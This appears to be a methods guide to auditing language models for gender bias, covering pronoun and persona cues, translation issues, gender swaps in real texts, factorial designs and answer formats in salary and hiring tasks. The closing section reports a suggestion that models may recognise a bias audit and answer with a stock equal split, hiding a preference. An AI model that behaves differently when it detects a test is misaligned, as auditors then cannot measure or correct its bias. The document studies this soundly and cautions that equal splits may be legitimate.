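Results from Geiger and colleagues show why an experiment should not use a passing "they" in place of a stated identity. The graduate's announcement of "they/them" pronouns raised GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation by $2,811, but replacing "The candidate" with "They" in the manager's prompt raised it by only $20. Geiger and colleagues note that the manager's "they" could refer to the graduate neutrally or as a non-binary person. The graduate's announcement is much more likely to indicate a non-binary identity, though some women and men also use "they/them".

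The clearest way to indicate that a user is non-binary is to state it directly, with parallel wording for the other conditions: "I am a woman", "I am a man", "I am a non-binary person". The non-binary statement may also suggest youth or political views, but that needs its own test. The analysis should report all three pairwise differences instead of placing the groups on one line, because "non-binary" is not a midpoint between the other two. Many of the gender differences Weeber and colleagues found involved non-binary personas, so omitting this condition can hide a good deal.

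### How models handle "they"

The word has several meanings, and context has to settle which one applies. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, distinguishes three:

- plural "they", for a group
- generic singular "they", for anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt"
- specific singular "they", for one particular person whose gender is unknown or non-binary

Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups to classify 174 real uses of "they" from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, classified 94.5 percent correctly, compared with 86.2 percent for the majority vote of the students and self-described language experts. It was least accurate on specific singular "they", the kind used in persona prompts, but even there it did no worse, within a margin of two percentage points, than the average of 20 people selected for accuracy.

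Hartmann's third category includes both non-binary people and people whose gender is unknown, so a correct classification doesn't show that a model takes the person to be non-binary. Tang and colleagues don't resolve this either, because their question about gender identity used "he", "she" and *neopronouns* (newer forms such as "xe") but not "they".

One fill-in-the-blank test measured how often models use the correct form of a pronoun after the prompt declares it. For "they", Claude 4 Sonnet was correct 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 98.2 percent, compared with an average of 31 percent for older models in an earlier version of the test. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24 percent for "they" and 21 percent for "he". With a few worked examples in the prompt, its score for "they" rose to 99.7 percent, so its low scores were probably due more to misunderstanding the task than to difficulty with the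 pronoun.

In freer writing, models sometimes treated one person as several. Kotek and colleagues describe a text about a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, in which "They seem fine" became a remark about "the Jacksons". In a salary experiment, a model that made this mistake might recommend a budget for two hires. Stating the number of people can reduce the risk, as in "I am hiring one engineer. They have five years' experience." Asking the model in a separate conversation how many people the prompt describes, and what gender it infers for each, would catch most of the remaining errors. The answer options should include "non-binary" as well as "unknown".

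"They" also needs a plural verb, so "She has" becomes "They have". Swapping "she" for "they" therefore changes two words, while swapping "she" for "he" changes only one.

### Languages that mark gender throughout the sentence

In German, articles, adjectives and most words for occupations change with gender as well as pronouns. The hiring manager's prompt shows the difference.

| Language | Woman's version | Man's version | Words that change |
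|---|---|---|---|
| English | "I am hiring a new software engineer. She has five years' experience. What should I offer her?" | "I am hiring a new software engineer. He has five years' experience. What should I offer him?" | 2 |
| German | "Ich stelle eine neue Softwareentwicklerin ein. Sie hat fünf Jahre Erfahrung. Was soll ich ihr anbieten?" | "Ich stelle einen neuen Softwareentwickler ein. Er hat fünf Jahre Erfahrung. Was soll ich ihm anbieten?" | 5 |

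All five changes express the same fact, so the German pair is still a matched pair. Making only some of them would produce a grammatical error or a contradiction, which the model might react to. But the repetition can strengthen the cue. A model may show a larger gender gap in German than in English because gender appears more often in the German text, not because the model associates gender with different salaries.

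The German job title "Softwareentwicklerin" always means a woman, but "Softwareentwickler" can mean a man or, as a *generic masculine*, an engineer of any gender, so it may be the weaker gender cue. In a dataset that uses job titles as gender cues, Gnadt and colleagues addressed this by specifying that the prompt was about a particular fictional person. Adding a man's first name, or adding "Mann" to one version and "Frau" to the other, would make the gender clearer still.

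Some English templates may have to be dropped in translation. When Gnadt and colleagues adapted an English set of questions about gender stereotypes into German, they dropped 27 templates, 13 of them because the German wording couldn't easily avoid gendered language.

Leaving out the gender cue is just as hard. German has two common nouns for a person of any gender, "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch", which is grammatically masculine. Gnadt and colleagues used both in their neutral prompts. The invented person's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in 53 to 80 percent of the texts, depending on the model. If the two nouns are equally frequent and have no influence, the figure should be close to 50 percent. The study used only six prompts, so other wording details may have contributed. A researcher who needs a German prompt without a gender cue should write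 one version with each noun and report both results.

A non-binary condition is even harder, because German has no established counterpart to singular "they". *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models with two German neopronouns, "xier" and "en", and two gender-neutral ways of writing occupations. After a masculine or feminine job title, the models almost always chose the matching pronoun, even without an earlier sentence to copy it from. After a gender-neutral title, they almost never chose a neopronoun unless the text had already used it. Accuracy fell sharply for all the pronouns when a sentence about a second person came in between, which is another reason to keep other people out of the prompt. Stating "Ich bin nichtbinär" ("I am non-binary") is probably a more reliable cue than using an unusual pronoun.

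Hindi marks gender on verbs, even in the first person. A woman applying for a job says "avedan kar rahi hoon" and a man says "avedan kar raha hoon", while English uses "I am applying" for both. Users therefore reveal their gender in ordinary sentences without meaning to, and translating a prompt from English may add a gender that the original didn't have. Some constructions avoid this, such as "Mujhe kitna vetan maangna chahiye?" ("What salary should I ask for?"), which is the same for everyone.

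*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, had to handle gendered wording in its Hindi prompts and gendered words for "professor" in both Hindi and German. It used one version with every gendered word in the masculine and another with every one in the feminine, then averaged the results, which were the same or very similar. This suggests that the gendered wording had little effect on how often models praised or corrected a user, but it doesn't show that salary advice would be equally stable.

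Some translations lose the gender cue. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in European languages, pairs sentences with "he said" and "she said". In Spanish both become "dijo", because speakers usually leave out the pronoun. Only the versions with a noun ("dijo el hombre", "dijo la mujer") still differ. When a pronoun pair is translated this way, the two prompts are identical and any difference between the answers is noise.

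## Writing the rest of the persona

After choosing the gender cue, the researcher has to decide what else to say about the person. If the prompt gives few details, the model may fill in the rest differently for a woman than for a man. But many details can determine the answer so fully that changing the gender has no effect. Both problems also arise when the researcher swaps the gender in a real text instead of writing the persona from scratch.

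### What a model adds to a thin persona

The prompt "I am a woman applying for a job as a software engineer" doesn't mention the applicant's specialty or current pay, or whether she has children. The model may fill these gaps differently for a man, as with the better-paid specialty in the earlier example, so two prompts that differ only in the gender word can lead it to assume other differences between the applicants. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how models divide up parental duties, cites a UNESCO report which found that, in the texts it examined, models linked women with home, family and children, and men with business, income and careers.

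Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, measured a similar effect with prices. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a grocery shopper looking at one of 40 products, priced at one of 11 levels between zero and twice the regular price. The prompt left blanks for facts that today's price can't change, such as what the shopper paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product and more days until expiry.

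The simulated purchases were also implausible. When 991 Americans answered a similar question, fewer bought as the price rose, but the model's shoppers bought most often at middling prices and less often when the product was cheaper. Gui and Toubia attribute this to the prompt's ambiguity. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that someone set the price at $5, or that the shopper happened to find it at $5, perhaps in an expensive shop. "I am a woman" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can describe this applicant with only her gender changed, or the typical woman who would send such a message.

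Gui and Toubia did not test gender, but their fill-in-the-blank check is easy to adapt. In a separate conversation, the researcher gives the model the woman's or the man's prompt, followed by "My specialty is ___, my current salary is ___ and I have ___ children." If the model fills in a blank differently for women and men, that detail is worth stating in the persona. Identical answers are less informative, because a model may make different assumptions when it gives advice than when it fills in blanks.

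Gui and Toubia's remedy is *unblinding*, which means describing the experiment to the model. They told the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and asked it to predict the customer's choice. Predictions improved for every GPT model they tested, by 1 percent to more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Unblinding suits researchers who want to simulate human respondents, but it would spoil a test for gender bias, because telling the model that gender was assigned at random also reveals what is being tested. In the salary example, the better way to reduce the ambiguity is to state more about the applicant.

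### What detail does to the gap

Adding more details can create other problems. For example, a model may give a detail too much weight simply because the prompt mentions it. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices. In another test, as they increased the number of facts about each simulated person from 14 to 30, the error fell and then rose again. Mentioning two children in a salary prompt could likewise make family affect the advice more than it otherwise would.

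A detail can also nearly determine the answer. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, put 42 questions about people to GPT-4, using 20 women's names and 20 men's names. Each question came with no context, with a description, or with a description and a relevant number. In the hiring questions, the description gave the candidate's years of experience and the number was the candidate's prior salary. The table shows the average salary offer GPT-4 recommended for two of the jobs.

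| Job | Context in the prompt | Men's names | Women's names | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | None | $75,675 | $74,640 | −$1,035 |
| Software developer | Experience | $70,012 | $69,117 | −$895 |
| Software developer | Experience and prior salary | $109,915 | $109,991 | +$76 |
| Lawyer | None | $83,218 | $79,580 | −$3,638 |
| Lawyer | Experience | $70,900 | $65,665 | −$5,235 |
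| Lawyer | Experience and prior salary | $128,990 | $129,595 | +$605 |

Years of experience hardly changed the gap for developers but widened it for lawyers. Prior salary removed the disadvantage for women in both jobs, and numbers had a similar effect in most other scenarios.

That result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would treat women when it has to use judgement. The developer's prior salary was $105,000, and the averages are so close to $110,000 that almost every answer must have been exactly that. GPT-4 apparently added about 5 percent and rounded, without using gender or anything else. In real use, relying on prior salary can also preserve an old pay gap. If a woman earned $5,000 less than a man in her last job, a model that adds 5 percent to each salary will recommend $5,250 less for her.

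Salinas and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and two later experiments complicate the idea that detail reduces bias. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated candidates for 177 occupations and had 29 models make hiring decisions. Twenty of the models had gone through *alignment*, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. All 20 favoured women, selecting them 13 percent more often overall than men with the same qualifications, partly because they gave women more credit for the same skills and experience. When a profile left out work experience, the models penalized women more than men. A comparison of ten models before and after alignment showed that alignment had introduced this extra penalty, which lowered women's chance of selection relative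 to men's by about 6 percent. The models therefore treated the same omission differently for women and men, which supports the worry about thin personas. But the finding also means that a fuller persona can show a larger gender gap than a thin one, in this case in women's favour.

The other experiment added detail about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview a candidate, and always included an instruction to avoid bias. The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were simple. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of women and Black candidates. One possible reason is that a stricter standard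 puts more candidates near the borderline, where a slight preference can change the decision.

The amount of detail in a persona therefore doesn't reliably predict how much that detail will affect the gap. A current salary nearly determines the next one, a specialty or a city only narrows the range, and a paragraph about company culture doesn't narrow it at all.

### The salary persona at three lengths

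The effect of detail is hard to predict, so the salary question is worth running with personas of several lengths. The table gives the woman's version of each, and the man's version only changes "woman" to "man".

| Version | Prompt | What the model still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | "I am a woman applying for a job as a software engineer. What starting salary should I request?" | Experience, specialty, city, hours, current pay, family |
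| Medium | "I am a woman applying for a full-time job as a backend software engineer in Denver. I have a computer science degree and five years' experience. What starting salary should I request?" | Current pay, quality of work, type of employer, family |
| Full | "I am a 30-year-old woman applying for a full-time job as a backend software engineer at a 200-person company in Denver. I have a computer science degree and five years' experience without a break, and I led the redesign of our payment system. I earn $112,000, and the advertised range is $115,000 to $135,000. What starting salary should I request?" | Little except how much of the range to ask for |

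The medium version is the best main test of believed gender because it states the facts most likely to justify a different salary but still leaves the model a judgement to make. The thin version matters if real users write that way, because they will then encounter the salary gap it produces.

Suppose the woman's recommendation is $5,000 lower than the man's in the thin version, $2,000 lower in the medium version and the same in the full version. The full version's result applies only to applicants who give their current pay and the advertised range, so the $2,000 gap in the medium version still stands. To find out whether the pay figures or the other added details closed the gap, the researcher can rerun the full version without the pay figures.

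### Swapping gender in an existing text

Invented personas tend to be tidier than real people. Researchers can instead start from a real document and make a second version with the other gender, as Gaebler and colleagues did with teaching applications. Rickman (2025) describes this method in unusual detail in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, which tested whether models summarize the care needs of older women and men differently. The study began with the records of 3,046 people receiving care from a London local authority and ended with texts about 617 of them.

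1. **Selecting the texts.** Social workers had written a short portrait of each person's needs. Rickman kept the 2,030 portraits with at least 200 words, then dropped duplicates and near-duplicates, as well as any portrait over 500 words, which was too long for the available hardware.

2. **Excluding what can't be swapped.** Some portraits would describe a different situation if the gender changed. Rickman removed those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, such as a history of mastectomy.

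3. **Cleaning.** Meta's Llama 3 reproduced each portrait, correcting spelling and punctuation as it did so. Without this step, only the swapped version would have contained the corrections, and the two versions would have differed in more than gender.

4. **Swapping.** Llama 3 then rewrote the whole cleaned text with the other gender. The records already used pseudonyms, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", "she" became "he", and "an older lady" became "an older gentleman".

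5. **Checking the pairs.** A program split both versions into sentences and counted the words in each, ignoring gender words and very common words such as "the". Rickman discarded every pair in which the number of sentences or any of the word counts differed. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

6. **Checking the measuring tools.** Rickman planned to compare the tone of the summaries with three automatic sentiment scorers, and first ran them on the unsummarized pairs. One of them rated the women's and men's versions of the same text differently, so Rickman dropped it.

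Four models then summarized both versions of every text at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, themes or individual words. Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms and 8 percent more mental health terms for men than for women. It called men "disabled" 18 times and women once, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one case, the summary for the man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary for the woman mentioned only "health complications". Gemma was leaving out women's conditions, which could matter in a service that allocates care by need. Invented diagnoses can't explain the pattern, because a search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 that were missing from the original text.

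The procedure has some weaknesses. Matching word counts don't guarantee matching content, since a swap that turned "knitting" into "fishing" would pass. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" removes the information that the person is married. Llama 3 also prepared the texts it was later tested on, which makes its clean result slightly less convincing, though this can't explain the differences in Gemma's summaries. Only a fifth of the original records remained after exclusions. The exclusions were necessary, but they removed some of the cases in which gender matters most, and Rickman notes that this method can't show how models handle them.

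### Gender cues that survive the swap

Changing names, pronouns and titles doesn't remove everything in a text that suggests gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The researchers left out names but added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a gender and an ethnicity, then asked models to guess both. The results for gender are *F1 scores*, which combine the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing at random between two equally common genders scores about 0.5.

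| Information in the résumé | Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| Qualifications only | 0.47 |
| Languages added | 0.47 |
| Activities added | 0.77 |
| Volunteering added | 0.86 |
| Hobbies added | 0.98 |

People who saw all the added details scored 0.96. When 18 models scored each résumé separately, the versions that suggested a man ranked above those that suggested a woman in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so ordinary résumés will usually contain fewer clues to gender.

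Real documents do seem to contain weaker signals of gender. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical training programme and changed every gendered word to its female form. A small language model trained to identify the applicant's gender had an average F1 score of 0.999 before the change and 0.577 after it, compared with about 0.48 for a coin toss. Its accuracy after the change was 63 percent, below the 69 percent it would have reached by always guessing "man". Some signal still remained, with "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" pointing towards women and "military", "combat" and "humble" towards men.

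Wording can reveal gender even without such topics. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender remained strongly recoverable after anonymization and gender-neutral rewriting. For one family of models, the words that helped identify gender included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" ("goal-oriented"). Because models wrote these résumés, the result may reflect how models portray women and men more than how people describe themselves. But *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers also pick up gender from the language of applications. Van Koevering and Field rewrote requests and found that style can affect a model's answer even when a name at the end of the request doesn't.

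The table lists cues to look for before swapping the gender in an engineer's résumé.

| Surviving cue | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sport or hobby | "Captain of the netball team" | Replace it with an activity common among women and men |
| Single-sex school or college | "Wellesley College" | Substitute a mixed college of similar standing |
| Women's or men's organization | "Member of the Society of Women Engineers" | Use a general professional body in both versions |
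| Career break | "2021–2022: caring for my children" | Keep the wording identical, and test pairs with and without the break |
| Writing style | Many hedges, or many words such as "goal-oriented" | Rewrite both versions plainly, or use originals by women and men in equal numbers |

A college can suggest an applicant's race and gender. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones, and models then favoured one racial group over the other. One of the four, Morehouse, is a men's college, so a résumé that mentions it would become contradictory if the researcher changed the applicant to a woman.

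Some gender cues may be worth keeping. Military service may be an applicant's most relevant experience, and Alexander and colleagues warn that neutralizing a letter can hide an applicant's good qualities and important experiences. But if the researcher keeps such details, the swapped version may seem less typical than the original, as with the man who knits.

Originals by both women and men make it possible to estimate this effect. Suppose the model recommends g dollars less for a woman and c dollars less for anyone whose details don't fit the stated gender. In a text originally about a woman, the man's version is the one that doesn't fit, and in a text originally about a man it is the woman's. The average differences, female minus male, are then

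D(women's originals) = −g + c

D(men's originals) = −g − c.

The average of the two gaps is −g, and half the difference between them is c. If the gap is −$1,000 in women's originals and −$5,000 in men's, then g is $3,000 and c is $2,000. The two sets need equal weight. With Rickman's mix of 361 and 256 texts, a simple average over all pairs would give about −$2,660 instead of −$3,000. The calculation also assumes that a poor fit costs women and men the same amount, which may not be true.

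### Crossing gender with other attributes

A matched pair about a White 30-year-old software engineer measures the gender gap only for White 30-year-old software engineers. The gap may differ for a nurse, a 55-year-old or a Black applicant, and repeating the same pair can't reveal this. In a *factorial design*, the researcher combines every value of each attribute with every value of the others, then compares the gender gap across the combinations. If the gap varies with one of the other attributes, gender has an *interaction* with that attribute.

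The hiring questions from Salinas and colleagues include a clear example. With no context in the prompt, GPT-4 recommended these average salaries for a security guard:

| | Men's names | Women's names | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names associated with Black people | $28,942 | $28,275 | −$667 |
| Names associated with White people | $28,846 | $29,000 | +$154 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

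−$667 − $154 = −$821.

A study with only White names would have found no penalty for women, because their gap of +$154 is small enough to be chance. Averaging over all the names would have given a gap of −$256, which describes neither group. Tan and colleagues found a similar reversal when models compared each résumé with a neutral one. Résumés with male details ranked higher than those with female details for Chinese and White candidates, but lower for Indian and Malay candidates.

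Gender doesn't always interact with the persona's other traits. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the advantage for women was about the same for Black and White candidates and for disabled and non-disabled ones. But the advantage grew with the occupation's hourly wage, so a study limited to low-paid jobs would have underestimated it.

Personality is another attribute that researchers can cross with gender. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, told six models to play a worker in India and write something for the job, such as a teacher's lesson plan. They used nine traits, among them agreeableness, openness and three antagonistic traits known as the *Dark Triad* (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Each trait had a high and a low version, which made 18 personality conditions. Two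 genders in each condition, plus a male, a female and a neutral persona with no personality, made 39 personas. The number of texts was therefore

(2 × 18 + 3) × 50 occupations × 2 languages × 6 models = 23,400.

The researchers scored each text by its most stereotyped sentence. They measured how similar that sentence was in meaning to a set of stereotypically male expressions and to a set of stereotypically female ones, then subtracted the female similarity from the male. A positive score therefore means more male-stereotyped language, but it doesn't show that the model treated anyone worse.

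Calling the persona a man raised the score and calling it a woman lowered it. Several traits shifted it further than the gender label did, including Machiavellianism, psychopathy, agreeableness and honesty-humility. Agreeableness, honesty-humility and conscientiousness also made the language more male-stereotyped, and only openness and emotionality clearly moved it the other way. The traits therefore don't divide as neatly as Kumar and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says that Dark Triad traits amplify stereotypes and prosocial traits tend to reduce them.

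A personality trait can also have a large effect on the score without changing the gender gap, if it raises the score by the same amount for female and male personas. Here, the traits moved the score in the same direction for both genders but further for male personas, especially with Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Those two traits therefore widened the difference between male and female personas, which a study without personality descriptions would have missed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers fitted separate statistical models for male and female personas and compared the results, without testing the interaction directly. The results also differed by language. Texts without a personality were more male-stereotyped in Hindi than in English for five of the six language models, while personality had a smaller effect in Hindi.

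Factorial designs grow quickly. Two genders, three ethnicities, three ages, five jobs and the three persona lengths make 270 versions of the salary question, and running each 30 times takes 8,100 queries. That is affordable, but interactions are harder to estimate precisely than the overall gender gap. In a balanced design with two groups, each group's gender gap is estimated from half the answers, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps, combines the errors of both. Its margin of error is twice that of the overall gap, so estimating it equally well takes four times as many answers.

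For the salary question, occupation and ethnicity are the best attributes to cross first, because hiring experiments have found that the gender gap differs across both. Age and seniority are reasonable additions. The researcher can draw the remaining details, such as the city or the degree, at random for each pair of profiles and keep them the same within the pair. The result then applies to a range of applicants without the researcher having to test every combination.

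## Choosing the task and the form of the answer

A model can treat two personas alike in one task and differently in another, and the form of the answer can also affect whether it looks fair. After choosing the cue and the profiles, a researcher therefore has to decide what to ask and whether the answer should be a number, a yes or no, a choice between people, a ranking or a piece of advice.

### The same personas in three tasks

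Sorokovikova and colleagues put the same gender labels into an exam, a grading task and a request for salary advice. They found almost no difference between genders in the exam, some in the grading and a pronounced difference in the advice.

The models played the personas while taking an exam that covered 18 subjects. Each comparison used only 100 questions, each asked once, so the exam could not have detected a small gap. Under the exact version of the researchers' significance test, two personas' scores must differ by at least six questions for the gap to be significant (p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03), and by more if each persona correctly answered some questions that the other got wrong.

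In the grading task, the user stated a gender, answered an exam question and asked whether the answer was correct. Significant differences were more common in this task, and in every one the model accepted women's answers more often than men's. It did so for both right and wrong answers, so the difference is not clearly an advantage. Suppose a model accepts 90 percent of women's correct answers and 30 percent of their wrong ones, compared with 85 and 25 percent for men. It is five points more lenient with women, but equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones for both genders. If the test had included only correct answers, this leniency would have looked like a higher estimate of women's knowledge. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that faulty training may have made models more agreeable towards groups that are usually the targets of bias.

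Of the 400 salary comparisons, 111 were significant, far more than the 20 or so that chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. But only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, and the rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant, so the overall rate is not the rate for gender comparisons. Still, some of the plotted averages show models advising women to request substantially less than men.

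The persona was the user in both the grading and the salary task, so its position can't explain why the results differ. Sensitivity might explain part of the difference, because each salary question had 30 runs and a dollar figure can move in smaller steps than a yes-or-no answer. Equal treatment in an exam is poor evidence of equal treatment in salary advice, so a study of salary advice has to ask the model for salary advice.

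### Five forms of answer

The table shows how the form of the answer changes the question about the software engineer.

| Form of answer | Example | What it can detect | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number for one persona | "What starting salary should I request?" | The size of a gap | Rounding |
| Yes or no | "Should I request $120,000?" | A gap that changes a decision | Nearly everyone gets the same answer |
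| Choice between two | "Which of these two engineers should I hire?" | A slight preference between similar people | Listing order and labels |
| Ranking | "Rank these four engineers." | Relative priority within a group | Listing order and the handling of ties |
| Free text | "How should I prepare to negotiate my salary?" | Differences in tone, content and omissions | Errors by whoever compares the texts |

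Numerical answers, such as ratings and salaries, are the easiest to analyse, but models usually round them. Suppose a model's salary recommendations are $2,000 lower for women before it rounds them to the nearest $5,000. For one profile, $119,000 for a woman and $121,000 for a man both become $120,000, and the gap disappears. For a slightly stronger profile, $121,000 and $123,000 become $120,000 and $125,000. If the profiles are spread evenly, the $5,000 gap appears in two-fifths of them, and the average gap is the correct $2,000. Testing many profiles therefore helps more than rerunning one. Ratings from 1 to 5 have the same problem, and it is worse when a model gives almost everyone a 4.

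A yes-or-no question matches many real decisions, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, but it shows a preference clearly only when the decision is close. If a model approves 50 percent of men, a given penalty for women might lower their rate to 45 percent. The same penalty, measured in log-odds, lowers a rate of 95 percent only to about 94 percent. A model that approves everyone shows no gap. For the salary question, the researcher can ask about a series of amounts, from $100,000 to $150,000, and find where the answer changes from yes to no for each persona. The difference between those amounts gives the gap in dollars.

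With some models, researchers can also read the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. Sorokovikova and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions and found that scores based on probabilities varied less between personas than scores based on written answers.

### Choosing between two candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The experiment covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. Every pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a model that ignored gender would have chosen the woman half the time.

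The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Women were also chosen more often than men in every profession, though the difference for carpenters was not significant. The preference tended to be stronger in professions with a higher share of women (r = 0.48), so a study of nurses alone would probably find a larger gap than a study of software engineers.

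Listing order had a larger effect than gender. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 showed a significant preference for that position. The two totals are enough to work out how gender and order combined. Let w be the chance that a model picks the first candidate when that candidate is a woman, and m the chance when it is a man. Then

(w + m) / 2 = 0.635 and (w + 1 − m) / 2 = 0.569,

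which gives w = 0.704 and m = 0.566.

| Candidate listed first | Chose the woman | Chose the man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man | 43.4% | 56.6% |

Rozado listed each gender first equally often, so the order of the candidates did not bias the comparison. Always listing the man first would have shown a preference for men, and always listing the woman first would have made the preference for women look about three times as large as it really was. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also reports that most models preferred the first-listed candidate when choosing who should receive something favourable.

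Rozado's follow-up experiments changed one feature at a time:

- **A gender field.** Adding "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" to the CVs raised the share of women chosen to 58.9 percent, which supports the view that the models were responding to gender and not to some other feature of the names.
- **Hidden names.** With "Candidate A" in place of every man's name and "Candidate B" in place of every woman's, the models chose Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time. They could not see anyone's gender, so this apparent preference for men came from the labels. When Rozado alternated the labels, the choices were evenly divided.
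- **Pronouns.** Adding "he/him" or "she/her" to one candidate's name raised that candidate's share to 53.0 percent. It helped both women and men, much as announcing pronouns raised salary recommendations for both in Geiger and colleagues' experiment.
- **One CV at a time.** When the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference after correction.

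The separate ratings and the choices could differ even if models judge women the same way with or without a man alongside. The two CVs in a pair were closely matched, so a model might well give both an 8, and the ratings would show no gap. A forced choice has to go to one candidate, so even a slight lean towards women would affect many of these close decisions. The figure of 56.9 percent is how often the models chose the woman from such pairs, and is a poor measure of how much higher they rate women. If one candidate were clearly better qualified, gender might rarely change the outcome. Rozado acknowledges that the experiment did not test this.

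### Rating and ranking the same people

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the form of the answer could explain why earlier studies disagreed about bias. The study gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, written under names that signalled race and gender. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

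The direction of the racial gap depended on the format. Models rated Black claimants 0.09 points above White claimants and gave Hispanic and Asian claimants smaller advantages, but in the rankings Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below White claimants. There was no such reversal for gender because the ratings showed no gender effect.

The gender gap in the money task was larger when the comparison was less obvious. In *transparent* prompts, a woman and a man made the same request in the same words, and only the names differed. In *disguised* prompts, their situations differed as well, and each situation appeared equally often with a woman's and a man's name. The average gap between women and men was $25 in transparent prompts and $102 in disguised ones. The $102 gap is only about 2 percent of the $5,000 each person received on average.

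These averages ignore which gender received more in each model, so they can't show a general preference for women or men. They also can't be negative, so random variation pushes them above zero. Disguised prompts allow more of this variation, because models rarely divide the money equally when the requests differ. Some of the increase from $25 to $102 may therefore be noise. Placebo pairs, which use two women's names in disguised prompts, would help estimate the size of that noise.

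Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, which rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. They planned 36 contrasts (three fields × three formats × four group comparisons), and none was significant after correction.

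Nine of the 36 contrasts compared women with men, and the other 27 compared Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants with White ones. Vohra and Ravikiran also estimated whether women did better relative to men in ratings than in rankings. The table gives this difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means women did better in ratings.

| Field | Ratings minus rankings, women relative to men | 95% confidence interval |
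|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.03 | −0.14 to +0.20 |
| Lending | +0.01 | −0.16 to +0.18 |
| Triage | −0.01 | −0.18 to +0.16 |

These results show no sign that the format matters for gender, but the intervals are wide enough to include a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, which is about the size of the whole gap in Rozado's separate ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence tests put tighter limits on some effects but covered only race.

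Their results do not refute Lukk's, because Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Some models in Lukk's experiment gave tied ranks anyway, in 13.6 percent of the transparent gender prompts, and the main analysis excluded these answers as invalid. This removed exactly the cases in which a model did not put one gender first. When Lukk counted them as ties, the gender differences in transparent rankings shrank by 14 percent. A researcher who uses rankings should therefore allow ties and count them as a difference of zero.

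Listing order mattered in this experiment too. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to say that order had the larger effect, but its effect was at least comparable. It looks weaker than in Rozado's experiment, perhaps because the applicants differed in quality, which left fewer ties for order to break. The models and the task also differed, which might also explain the weaker effect.

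### When the model recognizes the test

A model may recognize a test of bias when two applications shown side by side are identical except for the name, because such pairs are unusual. In Lukk's study, the typical model divided the money equally every time when the gender prompts were transparent, but 28 percent of the time when they were disguised. Lukk suggests that models may have recognized the audit or learned a standard response to such prompts. But an equal split is also the right answer when two requests are equally deserving, so it is not by itself evidence that a model is hiding a preference.

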